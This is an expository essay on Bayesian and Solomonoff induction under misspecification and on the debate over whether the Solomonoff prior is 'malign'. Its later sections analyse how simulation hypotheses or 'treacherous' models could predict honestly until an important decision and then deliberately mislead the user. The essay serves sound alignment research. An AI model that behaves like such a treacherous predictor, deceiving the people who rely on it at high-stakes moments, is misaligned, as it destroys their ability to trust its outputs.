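A third possibility is to use the shortest program that prints exactly the data and then halts, whose length is $K(x)$. In *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, Hutter (2005) warns that $2^{-K(x)}$ and $M(x)$ needn't predict equally well, although the two are roughly equal. On one universal machine, the shortest program for any string ending in 0 is one bit longer than the shortest program for the same string with its last bit changed to 1. The agent then predicts a 1 at every step, even if the data are all zeros.

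An agent that predicts with its single best hypothesis converges on noisy data if it chooses among stochastic hypotheses. Poland and Hutter's theorems apply to the class of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, so the two-part method learns every computable source with probability one, though perhaps very slowly. This is a strong argument for using stochastic hypotheses in an agent that keeps only one.

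### When the noise model is wrong

These convergence results assume realizability. In practice, people often use a small class of rules and give each rule an error rate, as with the two rain rules that were wrong on 1% and 10% of days. This assumes that a rule is equally likely to be wrong on every day. Grünwald and Langford show in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that if this assumption is false, the agent can prefer bad rules however much data it sees.

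In their setting, each example has a list of features and a label of 0 or 1, and a rule predicts the label from the features. Suppose 40% of examples are easy and 60% are hard. One good rule is always right on easy examples and wrong on a third of the hard ones, so its overall error rate is 20%. Infinitely many bad rules are also always right on easy examples but do no better than chance on hard ones, so their error rate is 30%.

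After 1,000 examples, about 600 have been hard. The chance that a particular bad rule was right on all of them is $2^{-600}$. But among the first $2^{600}$ or so bad rules, at least one probably was right on all of them. If the prior gives the $k$-th rule a weight of roughly $1/k$, stating such a rule takes about 600 bits.

| | Good rule | Lucky bad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes so far | about 200 | 0 |
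| Bits to state the rule | a few | about 600 |
| Bits for the labels, with one error rate for all examples | 722 | 0 |
| Bits for the labels, with separate rates for easy and hard examples | 551 | 0 |
| Error rate on new examples | 20% | 30% |

With one error rate for all examples, the lucky rule gives a description more than 100 bits shorter than the good rule does. It soon fails on new hard examples, but by then another bad rule has been lucky on all the data so far. Each agent that follows the rule with the shortest description therefore keeps an error rate of 30%. With separate error rates for easy and hard examples, the good rule's description is shorter by about 50 bits, so the noise model causes the failure.

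Grünwald and Langford prove that in problems like this, the two-part code and the rule with the highest posterior probability stay worse than the best rule even with unlimited data. The full Bayesian mixture does too, because nearly all of its weight goes to rules that have done well by luck. When the best rule has an error rate of 20%, their construction can push the agent's error rate up to almost 36%. This can happen with any prior weight below one on the best rule, even 99%.

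This is consistent with the regret bound for mixtures, which holds on every sequence, because the bound limits the logarithmic score and not the number of mistakes. Whenever the mixture predicts the wrong label, it has given the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit. Its average loss is at most about 0.72 bits per example, the same as for the good rule. Grünwald and Langford use this argument to prove an upper limit on the average rate of mistakes, but here the limit is about 72%, which is worse than guessing.

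The result depends on a very rich class of rules and a prior whose weights fall slowly. The possible damage is smaller if the weights fall faster, say as a higher power of $1/k$, and disappears if the class is finite. An agent with the universal class also avoids this particular problem when the source is computable, because some of its hypotheses have the right noise model.

Grünwald and Langford also describe a method that always approaches the best error rate in the class. It picks the rule $c$ that minimizes

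$$\hat e(c) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(c)) + \ln n}{2n}}$$

where $\hat e(c)$ is the fraction of mistakes on the $n$ examples so far and $P(c)$ is the prior weight. In the example, the good rule scores about 0.26 if its prior weight is 1/2, and the lucky rule scores about 0.46. This method keeps only one hypothesis and still does better than the mixture. Once realizability fails, how the agent scores its hypotheses can matter more than whether it averages them.

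### Tempering the likelihood

Another repair keeps the Bayesian mixture but makes it learn more slowly. The agent raises each hypothesis's likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1 before multiplying by the prior weight:

$$\text{posterior weight of } \nu \;\propto\; w_\nu\,\nu(x)^{\eta}$$

Ordinary Bayesian updating has $\eta = 1$, and an agent with $\eta = 0$ never learns. In the example with easy and hard examples, setting $\eta$ to 1/2 halves the number of bits the good rule needs for the labels, from 722 to 361. The lucky rule still needs 600 bits, so the good rule now scores better.

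*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) illustrates the problem with two hypotheses about a coin, one that it lands on heads 20% of the time and the other that it does so 80% of the time. If the coin is actually fair, the two hypotheses are equally bad. Each head in excess of the number of tails multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% hypothesis by four. After 1,000 flips, a typical excess of 32 heads gives odds of $2^{64}$ to 1, so the agent is almost certain of a hypothesis that is no better than the other. If the likelihoods are raised to the power $\eta = 0.1$, the odds are only about 84 to 1.

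They tested the method on fitting curves to data. Half the data points lay exactly at the origin. The others had random horizontal positions and noisy heights that averaged zero, so the best curve was a flat line. The agent could choose polynomials up to degree 50, and it assumed equal noise everywhere. With 100 data points, ordinary Bayesian averaging produced a curve that followed the noise and predicted poorly. Removing the points at the origin fixed the problem, even though those points lay on the correct line. Tempering with $\eta$ at about 0.4 also fixed it, without removing any data.

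The difficulty is choosing $\eta$. Grünwald and van Ommen found that the usual Bayesian methods give a value too close to 1, because they score $\eta$ by how well the mixture predicts. A mixture can have an excellent logarithmic score even when each of its main hypotheses predicts poorly. At each step, their method, SafeBayes, calculates the expected score of one hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, and it selects the $\eta$ with the best total. This favours a posterior whose hypotheses predict well individually. In their experiments, SafeBayes did much better than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) compares other ways statisticians have proposed to choose the exponent.

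The case for tempering depends on the agent's goal. Grünwald and van Ommen say that ordinary Bayes is fine for someone who cares only about the logarithmic score. Tempering helps with other goals, such as a small squared error or an accurate estimate of one's own reliability.

Tempering also requires hypotheses that assign probabilities other than 0 and 1. A single-sequence program gives the data a likelihood of either 0 or 1, and raising these numbers to a positive power doesn't change them. With random-input programs, the agent would have to discount the bits that reproduce the noise while counting the bits of code in full, so knowing each program's total length wouldn't be enough.

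## The argument that a simplicity prior is malign

A single-sequence program that fits all the noisy data so far may still fail at the next step by accident. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a blog post that the Solomonoff prior may also favour programs whose failures are deliberate. Each of these programs describes another universe, where agents influence what the program prints.

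A simulation hypothesis explains the data as coming from a simulation run inside another computable universe. A hypothesis is malign if it predicts well until a wrong prediction would serve the aims of agents it contains. Christiano claims that malign simulation hypotheses could have much of the posterior weight when someone uses the prior for an important decision.

The debate is still informal and has mostly taken place in forum posts. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a LessWrong index page that Abram Demski last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts, the newest from April 2025. One of them, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020), restates Christiano's argument in detail and adds numbers.

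### The premises

The argument has six steps:

1. Some very short programs describe universes that produce agents. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule, shows how little code a world with rich behaviour needs.
2. Some of these agents come to understand their own physics and notice that a short program could generate it. They infer that events in their universe affect the predictions of anyone who uses the prior.
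3. At least a few of them care about what happens in other universes, including ones where someone uses the prior to make an important decision.
4. They work out what data such a user would see, and their program's output matches those data.
5. Their program is shorter than the plain explanation of the same data, or not much longer, so it has a large share of the posterior.
6. When the decision comes, some of them give up accurate prediction in order to influence it.

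The third step adds little to the length of the description, even though it sounds the most far-fetched, because improbability is measured in bits. If only one civilization in a thousand has such aims, the description grows by about 10 bits.

The sixth step seems to require extra code to specify when the predictor turns malign, just as the earlier program needed extra code to switch from copying coin flips to printing only heads. Xu answers that the code describes only a universe, and that it needs no instruction to switch because the change in behaviour follows from what the agents in that universe want.

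Xu defines the prior with single-sequence programs, which are Turing machines that run without input, each weighted by its length. Others in the debate use machines that read coin flips. The six steps don't mention this difference and refer only to the lengths of the competing programs.

### Why a roundabout program could be shorter

Describing a second universe can, surprisingly, make a program shorter. Xu illustrates this with an imaginary version of Python in which the programmer must type every character of code ten times. Text inside quotation marks is exempt, and Python has a built-in command, `exec`, that runs quoted text as code. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is therefore to type `exec` with each character repeated ten times, then put an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. If the imaginary language had a safety feature that Python lacks, the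 shortest programs would bypass it.

The Solomonoff prior does not penalise long running times, so it favours short programs even if they are roundabout. To predict what a person types next, a program could simulate that person's surroundings, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. The universe probably had simpler initial conditions than the Earth did, so simulating all of it may take less code, even though the program then needs more code to locate that person's typing. A program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

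The possible saving comes from knowing where to look. Suppose the plain explanation is $a$ bits long. This covers the laws of physics, the starting conditions and the place where the program reads off the data. Most of the data streams that a program could read from a universe have nothing to do with anyone's decisions. Let $f$ be the share of the plain explanations' total weight that belongs to streams used in important decisions. Agents who care only about those streams can ignore the others, which raises the share of each relevant stream by a factor of $1/f$. Let $c$ be the number of bits needed to specify the agents' universe, the way its output is read, and the fraction of civilizations that take part. The simulation hypothesis then has a length of about

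$$c + a - \log_2(1/f)$$

It outweighs the plain explanation if $c$ is less than $\log_2(1/f)$. Writers on the subject call this saving the anthropic update.

Christiano adds that, averaged over all the places where someone uses the prior for an important decision, no distribution predicts better than the true distribution of data at those places. If the agents reproduce that distribution and keep predicting honestly, their share of the posterior should grow on average as data come in.

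### Xu's numbers

Xu estimates the length of a program for a suitable universe by using the Game of Life as an example.

| Part of the program | Estimate | How Xu reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 4 bytes | The shortest of several published programs has 6 bytes, about 4 of them information |
| Starting pattern | 8 bytes | An 8-by-8 box of cells, with one bit for each cell |
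| Reading out the data | 2 bytes | One cell, sampled at a large but easily described interval |

The parts add up to 14 bytes. Xu rounds this to 16 and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate. The smallest pattern known to grow forever has 10 cells, and a close variant of the game has a 12-cell pattern that copies itself. But copying falls far short of evolving intelligence, and Xu presents the 8-by-8 box as a non-expert's guess. The figure for the rules also favours the argument, since the same rules take 32, 39 or 96 bytes in other languages. Xu chooses the lowest figure because agents would focus on predictors whose universal machine makes their own universe simple. This assumes that every machine someone might plausibly use has some hospitable universe that can be described just as briefly on it.

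Xu estimates that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would use a universal machine that favours the agents' own universe, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Multiplying these gives an $f$ between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-12}$, which saves 30 to 40 bits. But the simulation hypothesis's extra length of 10 to 1,000 bytes is 80 to 8,000 bits. On these figures it is still at least 40 bits longer than the plain explanation, which therefore outweighs it by a factor of about a trillion or more.

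Xu compares the length of the agents' universe with the amount of data instead of making this subtraction. He estimates that the user's observations must contain at least a million bytes of information to show that the user has the Solomonoff prior, is making an important decision, and has a particular universal machine. He concludes that every surviving program is at least a million bytes long, which makes 1,000 bytes look negligible and leaves plenty of room to specify agents with an interest in this decision. He concedes that the reasoning has "some cart-horse issues".

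This comparison doesn't support the conclusion. A short program can print a million bytes, as the program for π shows, so a large amount of data doesn't require a long program. If the data contain a million bytes of real noise, both explanations must encode it, and only the difference in their lengths affects the odds. A difference of sixteen bytes is a tiny fraction of a million, but it changes the odds by a factor of $2^{128}$.

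Other estimates are more favorable to the argument. Christiano thinks that Turing machines with only two to four states could probably run universes hospitable to life. A machine with four states and two symbols has eight instructions. Each instruction takes 4 bits to specify the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, so the whole machine takes 32 bits. Christiano suggests that, once we set aside programs that do nothing interesting, agents who influence the output could have more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior weight. That puts $c$ at 20 to 30 bits, which Xu's saving of 30 to 40 bits would offset.

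The saving could also be much larger than 40 bits, because Xu's factors only compare users of the prior with one another. A program could also read its data from places with no predictor, such as the inside of a star. Excluding all such places makes $f$ smaller, and each halving of $f$ saves another bit.

However, the agents can't save much more than $d$ bits, where $d$ is the number of bits needed to define "an important decision made with this prior". A program could contain that definition, search simple universes for places that fit it, and print the data found there. This program already gives the relevant streams a share of roughly $2^{-d}$, and it makes the anthropic update without containing anyone who wants to mislead the user. The argument therefore works only if specifying a universe of agents who work out the definition for themselves takes fewer bits than writing the definition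 down.

Christiano expects the agents to have the shorter description, because describing a universal prior in its own language is cumbersome. A critic can answer that the agents' universe is also cumbersome to describe. Life that can reason about universal priors needs physics that supports general computation, and simple rules may produce a suitable computation about as easily as they produce suitable life. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either description's length.

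### What the data can rule out

Solomonoff's convergence theorem seems to limit the damage, because its bound on total expected error holds even if some hypotheses in the mixture are malign. A malign hypothesis that is 30 bits ahead of the plain explanation can give the observed bit half the proper probability 30 times before the two have equal weight. The agents therefore can't distort predictions about observed data indefinitely. Some critics conclude that enough data would remove the problem, though nobody can compute how much is enough.

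Christiano replies that some important decisions never produce feedback. If the user never learns whether a prediction was right, the hypothesis loses no weight for being wrong. Even with feedback, a single wrong prediction could cause a catastrophe before the hypothesis lost weight. He agrees that malign hypotheses would be unimportant if the user got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from mistakes.

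This reply is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't limit when errors occur. More data of the ordinary kind won't help either, because a malign hypothesis predicts ordinary data correctly. The user would need data that include decisions of the important kind, with known answers, before relying on the predictor for a real one. That is difficult if the user can't say in advance which decisions the agents would single out. (The theorem also doesn't cover worlds whose data depend on the predictor's own output.)

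*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) uses a counting argument to give the data somewhat more weight. A hypothesis on which the simulators intervene must specify when. Fewer than $2^{20}$ moments (about a million) have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so they make up at most about one in a million of a trillion observations. As such moments become rarer and pass without anything unusual happening, the predictor should learn that it isn't in that kind of simulation. Wyeth notes that one can treat all these deterministic hypotheses, each with its own moment, as a single stochastic hypothesis with an unknown moment of intervention.

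But this kind of learning is slow. The complexity of a moment grows roughly with the logarithm of the time, so Wyeth thinks simulation hypotheses could affect the predictor for many years, particularly around important events.

### What agents inside a program can know

Because everything that happens inside a program is computable, the agents can't calculate the uncomputable Solomonoff prior or simulate a world in which someone uses it exactly. The people they hope to influence must therefore be using some computable substitute.

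This makes the fourth step harder to defend. Anyone who designs a substitute for practical use will favour programs that finish quickly. A program that simulates a universe until life evolves, and keeps running while that life simulates other universes, is extremely slow. The agents would therefore have much less influence over predictors people might use than over the one that nobody can build.

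The agents would also have to model themselves. If a predictor includes their program among its hypotheses, then an exact simulation of that predictor contains a simulation of the agents, who are simulating the predictor, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one above it, so by the time the agents' simulation reached the decision, their own program would already have printed the relevant output.

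Defenders reply that the agents could reason about the predictor without simulating it. An expert advising a government can guess how officials will judge the advice without building a copy of the government. Problems that involve endless mutual prediction also often have good approximate solutions. A chess program's best move depends on what its opponent expects it to do, but the program can play well even if it treats distant moves as random.

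The problem with this reply is that a small approximation error can have large effects. Air has very little viscosity, but a theory of flight that sets it to zero gets the forces on a wing badly wrong, because it leaves out the thin layer of slow air at the wing's surface. Similarly, an approximate predictor may contain agents who use a cruder approximation, which in turn contains a still cruder one. Nobody has shown whether the errors stay small through all the levels.

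Rough reasoning is also much less useful for matching data than for understanding a decision. Suppose the agents' program gives each observed bit 1% less probability than the plain explanation does. It then loses about 0.0145 bits per observation, or 14,500 bits over a million observations, which a saving of 40 bits can't offset. The agents would need an accurate simulation of the user's world, which is possible in principle if that world is computable and its data don't depend on the predictor.

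Another objection is that the agents can't see what their program prints. A program has rules for running its universe and rules for writing output, and the output leaves no trace inside the universe. For every program that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally short one prints a 0. If there are 80 output instructions, each of which can write a 0, a 1 or nothing, there are $3^{80}$ possible sets of output rules. Choosing one takes about 127 bits, and nothing the agents observe favours any of them. If they learn that someone is still running their program to make predictions, they can infer that its output has matched the data so far, which seems to be a reason for them to carry on as before.

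Christiano answers that the plain explanation has a similar problem. Hardly any output rules would read off the data from a particular camera on Earth, and the people who built the camera weren't trying to make it easy to find. A program for the agents' universe has an advantage if the agents can influence a larger share of the possible outputs. His answer rebuts the claim that the fourth step is impossible, but it leaves $c$ uncertain by an amount that could easily exceed Xu's saving.

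Xu considers whether agents with different aims would cancel out each other's influence. He replies that a hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with its length, so the simplest suitable universe might dominate. He also considers whether the agents would need too much computation, and replies that they could spread the burden over many universes. If everyone distrusted the prior and stopped using it, however, the agents would gain nothing by influencing it.

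### A version without Solomonoff induction

Many of these objections concern features of the Solomonoff prior that the worry may not depend on. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, replaces the prior with an imaginary oracle, a superintelligent machine that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity is in a dispute with an alien civilization and asks the oracle whether the president will approve of the decision ten years from now if we go to war, and whether the president will approve if we give in to the aliens' demands.

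Ordinary reasoning suggests that war would turn out better, but the oracle also considers whether it is in a simulation. Decisions this important are rare in the real world, while a large civilization could easily run millions of short simulations of an oracle facing one. The oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation, so its future observations depend on what the simulators want. It judges that they are more likely to favour the aliens and predicts that the president will approve of giving in, an honest answer but one that is useless to the people who asked.

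Matolcsi regards Christiano's argument as a version of this story for an infinite universe. In a finite universe, the simulators have influence because they run many simulations. An infinite universe contains infinitely many real and simulated oracles, so comparing them requires a measure, which is a rule for how much each one counts. The Solomonoff prior supplies a measure based on description length, so a single simulation can outweigh the real world if it is easy enough to describe.

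This version avoids several earlier disputes. The simulators can live in a universe much like ours, so it doesn't matter whether a four-state machine can produce life. The oracle makes reasonable guesses about them, so it doesn't matter that the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable. But the argument depends on how many such simulations exist and what the people running them want, and there is no evidence about either. It also applies only to a predictor that reasons about simulations and acts on the result, whereas the Solomonoff prior includes simulation hypotheses automatically.

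Matolcsi blames the failure partly on a difference in perspective. A simulation of the oracle needn't include a farmer on the border, so the farmer has less reason than the oracle to expect to be in one. But he mainly blames people for asking the oracle for probabilities when they cared about expected value. Suppose a decision occurs once in the real world and a million times in simulations, but matters a billion times as much in the real world as in any one simulation. The probability of being in a simulation is 99.9999%, but the real world accounts for 99.9% of what is at stake. Someone who cares about expected value should therefore act as if the decision were real.

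This is a good reply for people making decisions, since it shows that believing in a simulation need not change what they do. But it doesn't fix a predictor that only reports probabilities. Anyone using its reports would have to find out how much of each probability came from simulation hypotheses and then reweight them.

### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth used to reject the argument because he thought the Solomonoff prior was the right way to reason. On that view, if the prior gives a high probability to our being in a simulation, then perhaps we should too, and nobody has been misled. He now thinks the prior leaves out our knowledge that any predictor of our universe is a physical object inside it, and that its data come from somewhere one could exist. Without this knowledge, ruling out stars and dust clouds as sources of the data takes extra bits. A simulation hypothesis already contains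 much of this information, since the agents running the simulation care only about places with decision makers.

This is the same saving as $\log_2(1/f)$, and Wyeth's account explains why it could be a mistake. If we know that our data come from a predictor, a hypothesis shouldn't gain credit for explaining that fact. (How many bits it gains depends on its bridge rule.)

Wyeth still doubts that the argument works. For it to work, the simulators' universe must have a short description, evolve intelligent life without special instructions, and do so fairly early, because a late time may take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other computable universes and have a lot of computing power. They may also need to coordinate with simulators elsewhere. Our own universe must be computable and preferably simple, and its predictors must be able to reason about the simulators.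 Even if all these conditions hold, he expects the simulation hypothesis to have no dramatic advantage at the start and to lose weight over time. He compares the argument to concluding that a thinking God created the universe because one exists as a thinking being.

A long list of conditions is weaker evidence against the argument than it looks, because each condition may add only a few bits. If six independent conditions each held in one out of a hundred candidate universes, together they would add about 40 bits. That would cancel all of Xu's saving, but would matter little if the true saving were several hundred bits. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw and that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

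### Whether it matters in practice

One reason to think the effect is small is that there are few simple universes and a great many complicated ones for the agents to influence. If $2^{100}$ data streams are equally important to the agents, each gets only $2^{-100}$ of their program's weight. But the plain explanation must also specify one stream, so this reduction alone doesn't determine which hypothesis has more weight.

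The practical doubts are stronger. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and Xu accepts that the argument might therefore be irrelevant to the real world. Christiano has applied roughly the same reasoning to the implicit prior of neural networks, but he also thinks the malignity of the universal prior is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. A predictor whose best hypothesis contains agents much smarter than itself is using its computing power badly, which he thinks is worth avoiding for other reasons.

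Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, disagrees in a review published with Xu's essay. She argues that Solomonoff induction is only a convenient setting for the problem, which she thinks threatens any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and can reason about which universes would simulate it. Such an AI wouldn't have to run the simulations, since it could infer what the simulators would do. She therefore doubts that penalizing slow programs would be enough.

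Xu suggests a different defence, in which very precise historical data determine which universal machine the predictor uses. Agents who couldn't predict the choice would lose the 20 to 30 bits of the saving that, by his estimate, come from favouring their own machine. This would work only if they found our history too computationally demanding to simulate and couldn't coordinate with agents in other universes.

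## Whether the hypothesis class changes the weight of simulations

The malign prior argument depends on the lengths of programs. Suppose a designer replaces a predictor's random-input programs with the matching stochastic hypotheses and keeps the full mixture. The new predictor gives every string exactly the same probability as the old one, by the equivalence theorem of Wood and colleagues. If simulators in another universe could distort the old predictor's answer to an important question, they can distort the new one's by the same amount.

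### Counting the malign share

The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen uses both descriptions in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, where he argues, against Christiano, that malign hypotheses don't make up most of the prior. He starts with one universal machine that reads coin flips. He then switches to a weighted list of all Turing machines, each of which turns coin flips into a probability distribution over outputs, so that he can examine one hypothesis at a time.

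The two descriptions can make the malign share look different even when simulators contribute the same amount to the prediction. Suppose a universe needs 60 bits of code and reads coin flips as it runs, and on one in eight of the possible tapes, life evolves and takes control of the output. In the list of stochastic hypotheses, this universe is a single entry with weight $2^{-60}$, and someone might call the whole entry malign. But that hypothesis gives the simulators' part of its output a probability of only 1/8, so they contribute $2^{-63}$ to the prediction. Among the random-input programs, an eighth of the tapes that start with those 60 bits lead to simulators, and the total weight of those tapes is also $2^{-63}$.

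Cohen's list changes the weights. He gives all the machines with $n$ states a combined weight of $6/(\pi^2 n^2)$, divided equally among them, whereas a universal machine sets the weights by the lengths of its code words. This difference could make a simulation hypothesis more or less likely by a large constant factor. But a designer could keep random-input programs and make the same change by choosing different code words.

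### What noise does to the odds

Noisy data might still seem to favour one side, since a simulation has to reproduce the noise as well as the pattern. In an invented example, the plain explanation of some data takes 800 bits and a simulation hypothesis takes 780, so the odds favour the simulation by $2^{20}$ (about a million) to 1. The predictor then observes a million flips of a fair coin.

| | Plain | Simulation that treats the flips as fair | Simulation that needs 1.0001 bits per flip |
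|---|---|---|---|
| Bits for the hypothesis | 800 | 780 | 780 |
| Bits for the flips | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Total | 1,000,800 | 1,000,780 | 1,000,880 |
| Odds against the plain explanation | – | $2^{20}$ to 1 in favour | $2^{80}$ to 1 against |

With stochastic hypotheses, the predictor multiplies each prior weight by the probability of the flips. If both hypotheses treat the coin as fair, the noise cancels:

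$$\frac{2^{-780}\times 2^{-1{,}000{,}000}}{2^{-800}\times 2^{-1{,}000{,}000}} = 2^{20}$$

With random-input programs, the predictor compares tapes. The plain explanation's tape starts with 800 bits of code and the simulation's with 780, each followed by the same million bits that supply the flips. Each new flip rules out half of the remaining tapes for each hypothesis, so the odds stay at $2^{20}$ in favor of the simulation.

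The simulators can't avoid this added program length by living in a universe without chance. If their universe is as deterministic as the Game of Life and they run one simulation for every possible series of flips, the program needs an index to pick out the simulation that matches the data. The index takes one bit per flip, like the branch index in the many-worlds program.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the simulators get the odds slightly wrong. A hypothesis that assigns heads a probability of 50.6% needs on average about 1.0001 bits for each flip of a fair coin. Over a million flips it loses 100 bits, which turns a lead of 20 bits into a deficit of 80. The lead is gone after 200,000 flips. The calculation is the same for random-input programs. A machine that simulates the 50.6% coin by treating its tape as a binary fraction prints these particular flips with probability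 $2^{-1{,}000{,}100}$.

Noise is also very unlikely to help a simulation. If the coin is fair, Ville's inequality implies that a given rival has a probability of at most $2^{-k}$ of ever gaining $k$ bits on a hypothesis that treats the coin as fair. The chance of gaining 20 bits by luck is therefore less than one in a million.

Coin flips are an easy test for the simulators, though, because anyone who understands the coin can give the right odds. Weather or human speech would be a harder test, and the losses from an approximate simulation would add up in the same way whether the hypotheses were deterministic or stochastic.

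### How a simulation shortens the bridge rule

If the simulation's lead doesn't come from the form of the hypotheses or from noise, it must come from the 780 bits. Kosoy traces this lead to the bridge rule, the part of a hypothesis that specifies where in the described universe to read off the observations.

In her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, she explains this with a story. You wake up with no memories, surrounded by wizards who have summoned you to save their world. You work out the laws of that world, which are simple, but they don't explain why you are the summoned being rather than a milkmaid in a nearby village or a clump of water in the sea. A simulation would explain it, because simulators who want to influence the wizards' world would concentrate on the being with the power to save it. They would also write that being's experiences into whatever part of their own universe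 is easiest to describe.

Kosoy calls a predictor Cartesian if its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. Such a predictor needs a bridge rule, and a malign hypothesis can have a shorter one than the plain explanation does. To continue the invented example, suppose the plain explanation's 800 bits consist of 300 for physics and 500 for the bridge rule. The malign hypothesis also includes the 300 bits for physics, but the simulators care only about important decisions, so they need just 400 bits to pick out this predictor. Describing the simulators' universe and how to read its output takes another 80 bits, for a total of 780.

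Kosoy earlier held a different view. In a discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post by Cohen about a predictor that imitates a human, she first argued that a malign hypothesis could have a large advantage only if it gave a shorter description of our laws of physics. That would be strong evidence that we were in a simulation, in which case we would have bigger problems than AI. She withdrew the argument after concluding that Christiano was right about the bridge rule. A simulation hypothesis can explain why the predictor is at a point suitable for an attack even if it explains nothing new about physics.

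### A random automaton as the bridge rule

In the same discussion, Kosoy sketched a prior meant to remove the advantage. It has separate parts for physics and for the bridge rule. Physics may have a short description but take enormous computing power to run, while a bridge rule may be long to describe but easy to run. She defines the prior by a sampling procedure:

1. Draw a program from the Solomonoff prior. This is the physics.
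2. Choose a number $n$ from a simple distribution that favours large values, such as one proportional to $n^{-1-\alpha}$ with a very small $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, for example, $n$ exceeds a million about 87% of the time.
3. Draw a random finite automaton with $n$ states. An automaton of this kind has no memory except its current state, and a table gives the next state for each symbol it reads. Every entry in the table is chosen uniformly at random.
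4. Feed the program's output through the automaton. The result is the predicted data.

Kosoy proposes giving every hypothesis a large automaton, whether or not it needs one, so that a hypothesis with a short bridge rule gains nothing. She acknowledges that the new prior differs from the old one only by a constant factor, but the simulators' advantage is also only a constant factor. Her proposal changes the weights but leaves open whether the hypotheses are deterministic or stochastic, because a designer could implement the random table with extra coin flips on the tape or average over the tables in a stochastic hypothesis.

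Christiano had considered something similar and found a problem with "giant" universes. A very short program can run every possible computation, as Schmidhuber's Great Programmer does. If the prior doesn't penalize long bridge rules, a hypothesis can use this program as its physics and let the bridge rule select whichever computation fits the data. The prior would no longer favour simple physics.

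Kosoy replied that the bridge rule isn't free, because its table is random and most random tables are useless. Suppose selecting the right computation takes a 20-bit program, which needs about 20 particular states, and the automaton has 1,024 states. There are roughly $1{,}024^{20}$ ways to assign the 20 roles to states. Each of the 20 states has two table entries, one for each input bit, and each entry is right with probability 1/1,024. The chance that the automaton contains the selector is therefore about

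$$1{,}024^{20}\times 1{,}024^{-40} = 2^{-200}$$

Writing the 20-bit program into the physics instead would reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of only $2^{20}$, so there is no reason to expect the favored hypotheses to have their complexity in the bridge rule.

This answers Christiano's objection, but the same arithmetic seems to count against the proposal. A genuine bridge rule that needs 20 particular states would also carry a penalty of about 200 bits. Simulators who can already produce the right data need only a one-state automaton that copies its input, with a penalty of about 10 bits. The plain explanation could put its bridge rule into the program instead, but then it would have its old disadvantage. Kosoy expected it to be provable that two predictors in the same universe with roughly the same information would reach similar conclusions as $\alpha$ approaches zero. Without such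 a proof, it is hard to tell whether the simulators lose anything.

Christiano also worried more generally that the bridge rule is only one of the ways in which a universal prior is predictably wrong, and that simulators could exploit any the designer missed, such as a poor choice of programming language. He preferred to make the predictor at least as good at reasoning as the simulators. If they noticed that some decisions matter more than others, the predictor should also take this into account and give more weight to being in one of those decisions. Kosoy thought that most mistakes in the prior would be harmless, because a prior biased towards some kind of universe also favours simulators who evolved in such universes. These simulators would tend to share the bias and concentrate on universes of that kind, which would make them worse at predicting ours.

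Kosoy's later theory, set out with Appel in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, is more radical and tries to do without bridge rules altogether. She says that malign hypotheses would still exist but would lose their "astronomical advantage". She asks what a simulation could explain about the laws of physics, without a bridge rule, that the true hypothesis doesn't. It might explain the value of a physical constant, if simulators had some reason to prefer that value. But she thinks this would be real evidence for a simulation, and a predictor would be right to believe in one.

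In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano replied that removing bridge rules takes away only one of the simulators' advantages, since they also gain by concentrating on influential decisions. A predictor that stays cautious while its hypotheses disagree can't help much if malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the weight. The benign explanation must therefore come within about 30 bits of the malign ones, and he doubted that removing bridge rules would be enough.

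### The ratio of malign to true weight

Kosoy uses $\epsilon$ for an upper bound on the total prior weight of all malign hypotheses and $\delta$ for a lower bound on the weight of the true one. The ratio $\epsilon/\delta$ measures how serious the problem is and determines how many queries a cautious predictor may have to make. In the invented example with 780 and 800 bits, the ratio is $2^{20}$.

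Christiano gave a significant probability to a ratio of $2^{100}$ or more. He was thinking of models a trillion bits long, and 100 bits is a tiny fraction of that, so it wouldn't surprise him if the intended model took 100 bits more to specify than an effective treacherous one. He would be more surprised if the two lengths were almost exactly equal.

Cohen's best guess was that the difference is in the opposite direction. A treacherous model has to compute the truth to predict well, and also compute when to depart from it. The part that computes the truth should therefore be shorter than the whole model.

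Christiano answered that part of a computation can take more bits to write out than the program that produces it. For example, a 500-bit program might generate a million-bit table and then look things up in it. Similarly, a short program for a simple universe could produce simulators who work out a detailed model of a human, and that model might be very long if written directly.

A defender of Cohen's view could propose a program that uses the simulators' work without their motives. It would run their universe until they had built an accurate model of the human, then use that model to make honest predictions. Christiano recognized that the central question is whether this always works. If it does, the simplest model is already safe and no further defence is needed. Cohen agreed, and said this was his main view but he worked on defences in case it was wrong.

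However, this move reduces the weight, because the program must find the model somewhere in the simulators' universe, whereas simulators who want to influence the prediction will put their output where a short instruction can read it. Treachery also reduces the weight, because only some civilizations will attempt it. Nobody has shown which reduction is larger.

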